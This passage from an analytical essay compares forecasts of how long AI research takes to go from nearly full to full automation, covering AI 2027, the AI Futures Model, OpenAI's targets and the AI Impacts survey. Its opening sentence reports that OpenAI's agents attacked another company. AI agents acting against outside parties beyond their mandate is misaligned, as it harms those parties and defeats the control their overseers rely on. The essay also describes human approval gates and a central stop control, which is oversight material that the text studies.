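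OpenAI did accept real delays in 2026. It may have had little choice after its agents attacked another company, and a pause of days or weeks slows research much less than a permanent two-day wait in a very fast cycle. But it also proposed rules that would slow its future training. Laboratories can also slow down without an accident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

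If AI companies coordinated, those that keep human approval would lose less ground to the others. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders want common standards that require every company to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

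Commitments to slow AI development or keep human approval are hard to verify. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. Outsiders would find it even harder to check whether a laboratory's reviewers read what they approve.

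Most routine approvals will probably disappear, while a few large ones remain. A laboratory makes too many code changes and agent decisions for people to check them all, a mistake in one usually does little harm, and automatic checks are already in place. Starting a frontier training run or giving a model wider access is rare enough for people to consider each case. How much these remaining approvals slow research depends on how often they are needed. A two-day approval for every experiment gives a ceiling of 15 in the earlier example, but a two-day approval for every 180-day run gives one of 90.

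It is harder to forecast when a company will stop requiring human approval than when AI will be able to do a hard task, because benchmarks give at least some indication only of the latter. A company whose models can already do everything else can remove this last limit on automation in a day by changing a rule, or keep it for years after the models have passed every test.

Laboratories can also reimpose a limit on speed at any time by restoring a human veto, even though they don't normally lose the ability to automate a task once AI has learned it. OpenAI has built a central control that, according to IT之家, can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A laboratory that had removed every routine approval could therefore bring its AI research to a complete halt in less than a minute, until somebody agreed to restart it.

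## Forecasts of the interval between nearly full and full automation

Most forecasts of automated AI research give a single date. A few give two, one for when AI does most of the research and one for when it does all of it. The gap between the two dates is a forecast of how long the remaining tasks will take to automate. Published gaps range from about four months to 69 years, partly because forecasters measure between very different milestones.

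### From coder to researcher in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario draws on a separate forecast of what happens once AI has mastered programming, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which divides research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. The first milestone is the *superhuman coder*, an AI that handles the carrying out. It does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the best coder at the company developing it, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its researchers on 5% of its computing power. The *superhuman AI researcher* meets a similar standard for the whole job, including choosing experiments.

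AI reaches each milestone only when it has every ability the milestone requires, including its weakest. One coding task that is hard to automate would therefore delay the superhuman coder but would not lengthen the interval that follows.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed the coder would arrive in March 2027. They then asked how long people would need to get from the first milestone to the second without AI's help or additional chips.

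| What the superhuman coder still lacks | Probability | Time for people alone | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None | None |
| New training environments | 25% | 2 years | 2 months |
| New training environments that take far more computing power | 30% | 5 years | 6 months |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | 5 years | 6 months |

The last column is calculated roughly from their estimates of how much AI speeds up research. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and wait for the results. By the time there was a superhuman researcher, research would be 25 times as fast. Their simulation gave a median interval of 0.3 years, with a 10% chance of more than 0.95 years. Four forecasters from FutureSearch,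 a forecasting company, gave a median of 0.55 years.

This interval starts at a fivefold speedup, which by Amdahl's law corresponds to automating about 80% of the work. Kokotajlo's prediction of one day from 99% to full automation therefore covers only the end of the interval.

Someone who expects the last tasks to be hard could accept every figure in the "people alone" column. The forecast is short because it assumes that AI that can't yet choose experiments still speeds up the search for whatever is missing. If research went only twice as fast until somebody made the scientific advance, the last case would take two and a half years instead of six months. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that both the human times and the speedups depend heavily on intuition.

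### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model starts from an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, so that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It must complete every coding task without help, but it doesn't have to beat people at every one. The next milestone is again a superhuman AI researcher, now defined as an automated coder with the research taste of the best human researcher. After that comes *TED-AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

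In the model, the time between an AI coder and an AI researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when it masters coding, and how fast that taste improves. The model treats taste as a single quantity, so its interval is probably too short if taste is really several skills.

The published dates are for the automated coder and TED-AI. The January TED-AI dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the rest are taken or derived from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

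| Median forecast | Automated coder | TED-AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | About 1 year |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Early 2032 | January 2035 | About 3 years |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 | About 3 years |

These gaps are probably longer than the interval for AI research alone, because TED-AI also has to master other kinds of cognitive work. Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, so his median for that interval was under three years. Yet his median dates for the automated coder and TED-AI, which comes before superintelligence, were about three years apart. In the model, when the automated coder arrives late, progress afterwards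 also tends to be slow, which pushes back the median date for TED-AI.

Lifland's gap was only one year in April 2025. It probably grew because the new model's forecast of AI improving its own research taste is less optimistic. *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of research speed would take about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer. The doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

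The April update moved both milestones about 18 months closer and left the gaps almost unchanged. The new evidence was about coding agents, so the forecasters learned little from it about what happens after coding.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. With those values, uplift minus one grows from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

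This method also implies a pace for the last few percent. If we treat the uplift as an Amdahl ceiling, 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share of coding, then uplift minus one equals f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to human work. When that ratio doubles every five months, f takes about 17 months to go from 90% to 99%, and it never reaches 100%.

In the full model, the share of coding tasks that are automated follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so it reaches 100% at a definite level of capability. The forecasters chose this because they find it unrealistic that people would always stay better at some important coding tasks. Another setting determines whether AI automates the tasks nearly all at once or leaves a long tail, so the model can represent either side of the debate. However, it assumes that automation finishes, while Tadepalli's formula assumes that it doesn't.

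The August update also made very fast finishes less likely, because it now assumes that a better algorithm improves the AI only after a new training run. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, added a 25% chance that unknown delays make the step from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months.

Halstead also mentions preliminary tests by P-Zero Research that point towards a shorter interval, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. If that carried over to real decisions, an automated coder might have little left to learn. But the agents in the shadow evaluations judged evidence badly on open questions, so AI research taste may be much better on questions with verifiable answers than on open ones.

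### Dates from OpenAI and Jack Clark

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI was targeting an intern-level research assistant for September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher for March 2028, 18 months later. OpenAI declared the first target met on 6 September 2026. It defines an automated research intern as one that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

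This start is a long way from nearly full automation. In the months before the announcement, people intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, about three-quarters of the combined total. eWeek points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

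The second target isn't full automation either, since OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without people. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If OpenAI meets its second target on time, the interval between nearly full and full automation might not begin until March 2028.

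Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has given odds for full automation but no date for nearly full automation, so his forecast doesn't imply an interval between them. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He also gives a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means the end of 2027, and the later figure is exactly 60%, his odds imply a 43% chance of it happening during 2028 if it hasn't happened before. These odds concern what AI could do, and a company with such a system might still keep people in charge of building the next one.

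### Why every task and every job were 69 years apart

The longest gap comes from a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers who had published at six leading AI venues when two milestones would be reached. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* means that, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. The median dates were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, a gap of 69 years.

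There should be hardly any gap under these definitions, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, since both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers use them. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* includes the view that full automation of labor should come only slightly later, even allowing for costs, legal limits and people's preferences.

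Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the questions about tasks and jobs, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. Those asked about jobs first had to estimate when particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to notice obstacles that are less obvious when they consider "every task" in the abstract. Answers also changed when participants gave the probability for a given year instead of the year for a given probability.

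So the 69-year gap doesn't measure how long researchers expected the last jobs to remain unautomated. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and jobs into a single estimate, and finds that the earlier date, for tasks, has been reported far more widely.

The same effect could distort forecasts about AI research. People asked about "AI that can do all AI research" may imagine one very capable model. They would probably give a later date if they had to go through Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks and name the last one to be automated. A survey could ask the same people both questions and have them explain any difference between their answers.

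### What each forecast assumes about the remainder

| Forecast | From | To | Interval | What happens to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 months | AI may already have the missing skills; otherwise faster research soon supplies them |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | TED-AI | 1 year | Research taste improves quickly as one skill |
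| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | TED-AI | 3 years | Research taste improves more slowly as one skill |
| OpenAI | Research intern | Supervised AI researcher | 18 months | The hardest tasks become bottlenecks, and people stay by choice |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | Every job | 69 years | Depends on the question |

Davidson's 2023 median forecast for Open Philanthropy was that going from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks would take three years. This is in the same range as the AI Futures forecasts, although Davidson's interval starts at a much earlier stage of automation.

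Even the milestones that end these forecasts can leave out some of the last tasks. In the AI Futures Model, an AI qualifies as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of American remote jobs. A reader of the April update objected that forecasting mastery of "virtually" all tasks is like forecasting when spaceships will go almost as fast as light, since 99% of light speed is much harder to reach than 98%. The superhuman AI researcher milestone avoids this problem because it requires an AI that makes every human researcher unnecessary.

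The AI Futures forecasts leave out human choices about how fast to proceed. Since August 2026, they have explicitly assumed that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Any delay from a required approval, or from a pause like OpenAI's in 2026, would add to the forecast intervals.

### Disagreements about the tail and about the start

In their April forecasts for the automated coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland appear to disagree about the starting date. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland replaced Kokotajlo's settings with his own one at a time to find the cause of the difference.

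| Settings | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| All of Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Time horizon doubles every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| The coder also needs an 80% time horizon of 125 years instead of 1 year | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's | November 2029 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement about the present pace of progress accounts for four of the 18 months. The other 14 come from their disagreement about how hard the hardest coding work is. Kokotajlo requires less reliability from an automated coder than Lifland does, and thinks the tasks it has to do are shorter. They also count hours differently when many people work on a task in parallel, which is how a task's length can exceed a working lifetime.

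Going from one year to 125 years requires seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model they take only 14 months because they speed up, so a very long tail adds much less time than it would on METR's straight trend.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the period after the automated coder differ most in how fast research taste improves. Kokotajlo sets this rate at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Changing only this rate to Lifland's value lengthens Kokotajlo's interval between the automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

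The assumption that doublings speed up may matter more than any of these. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this assumption can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't separate coding from taste. It forecasts when AI research becomes nearly automated but not what follows, so it gives no second date for calculating the interval.

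Forecasters who agree about benchmark progress can still expect very different intervals between nearly full and full automation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree more about how much benchmark scores matter than about how quickly they will rise. If Erdil is right, much of the remaining work lies in tasks that benchmarks miss, and rising scores don't show how long those tasks will take to automate.

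### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can check a forecast of the interval yet, because even the superhuman coder has not arrived. The forecast dates for the milestones have moved by more than the intervals themselves. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was about 2070. It moved to 2027 in late 2022, to December 2030 in January 2026, and to mid-2029 that April. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025, and 2035 in January 2026. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave early 2031 as a median for full automation of AI research, then revised related dates in the same thread and said these views weren't very stable.

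Some of the changes in the forecasts came from correcting mistakes. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) records a first revision, within weeks of publication, that noticeably lengthened the timelines. The December 2025 model then moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder back by three to five years. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the coder arrives. The old model had ignored that software gets harder to improve, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Both errors affected the estimate of how much partly automated research speeds itself up, which is also what makes the forecast intervals so short.

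The *AI 2027* scenario has done better than its timelines model. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. They considered its section on early 2026, about automated coding, very accurate, but its prediction that China would concentrate its AI projects by mid-2026 had not come true. They were grading their own work, and only the part of the scenario that comes before the superhuman coder.

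By its own measurements, OpenAI met its first target on schedule. That target, an AI intern that works under close direction, is much easier to recognise and to declare finished than a system that does all of researchers' work.
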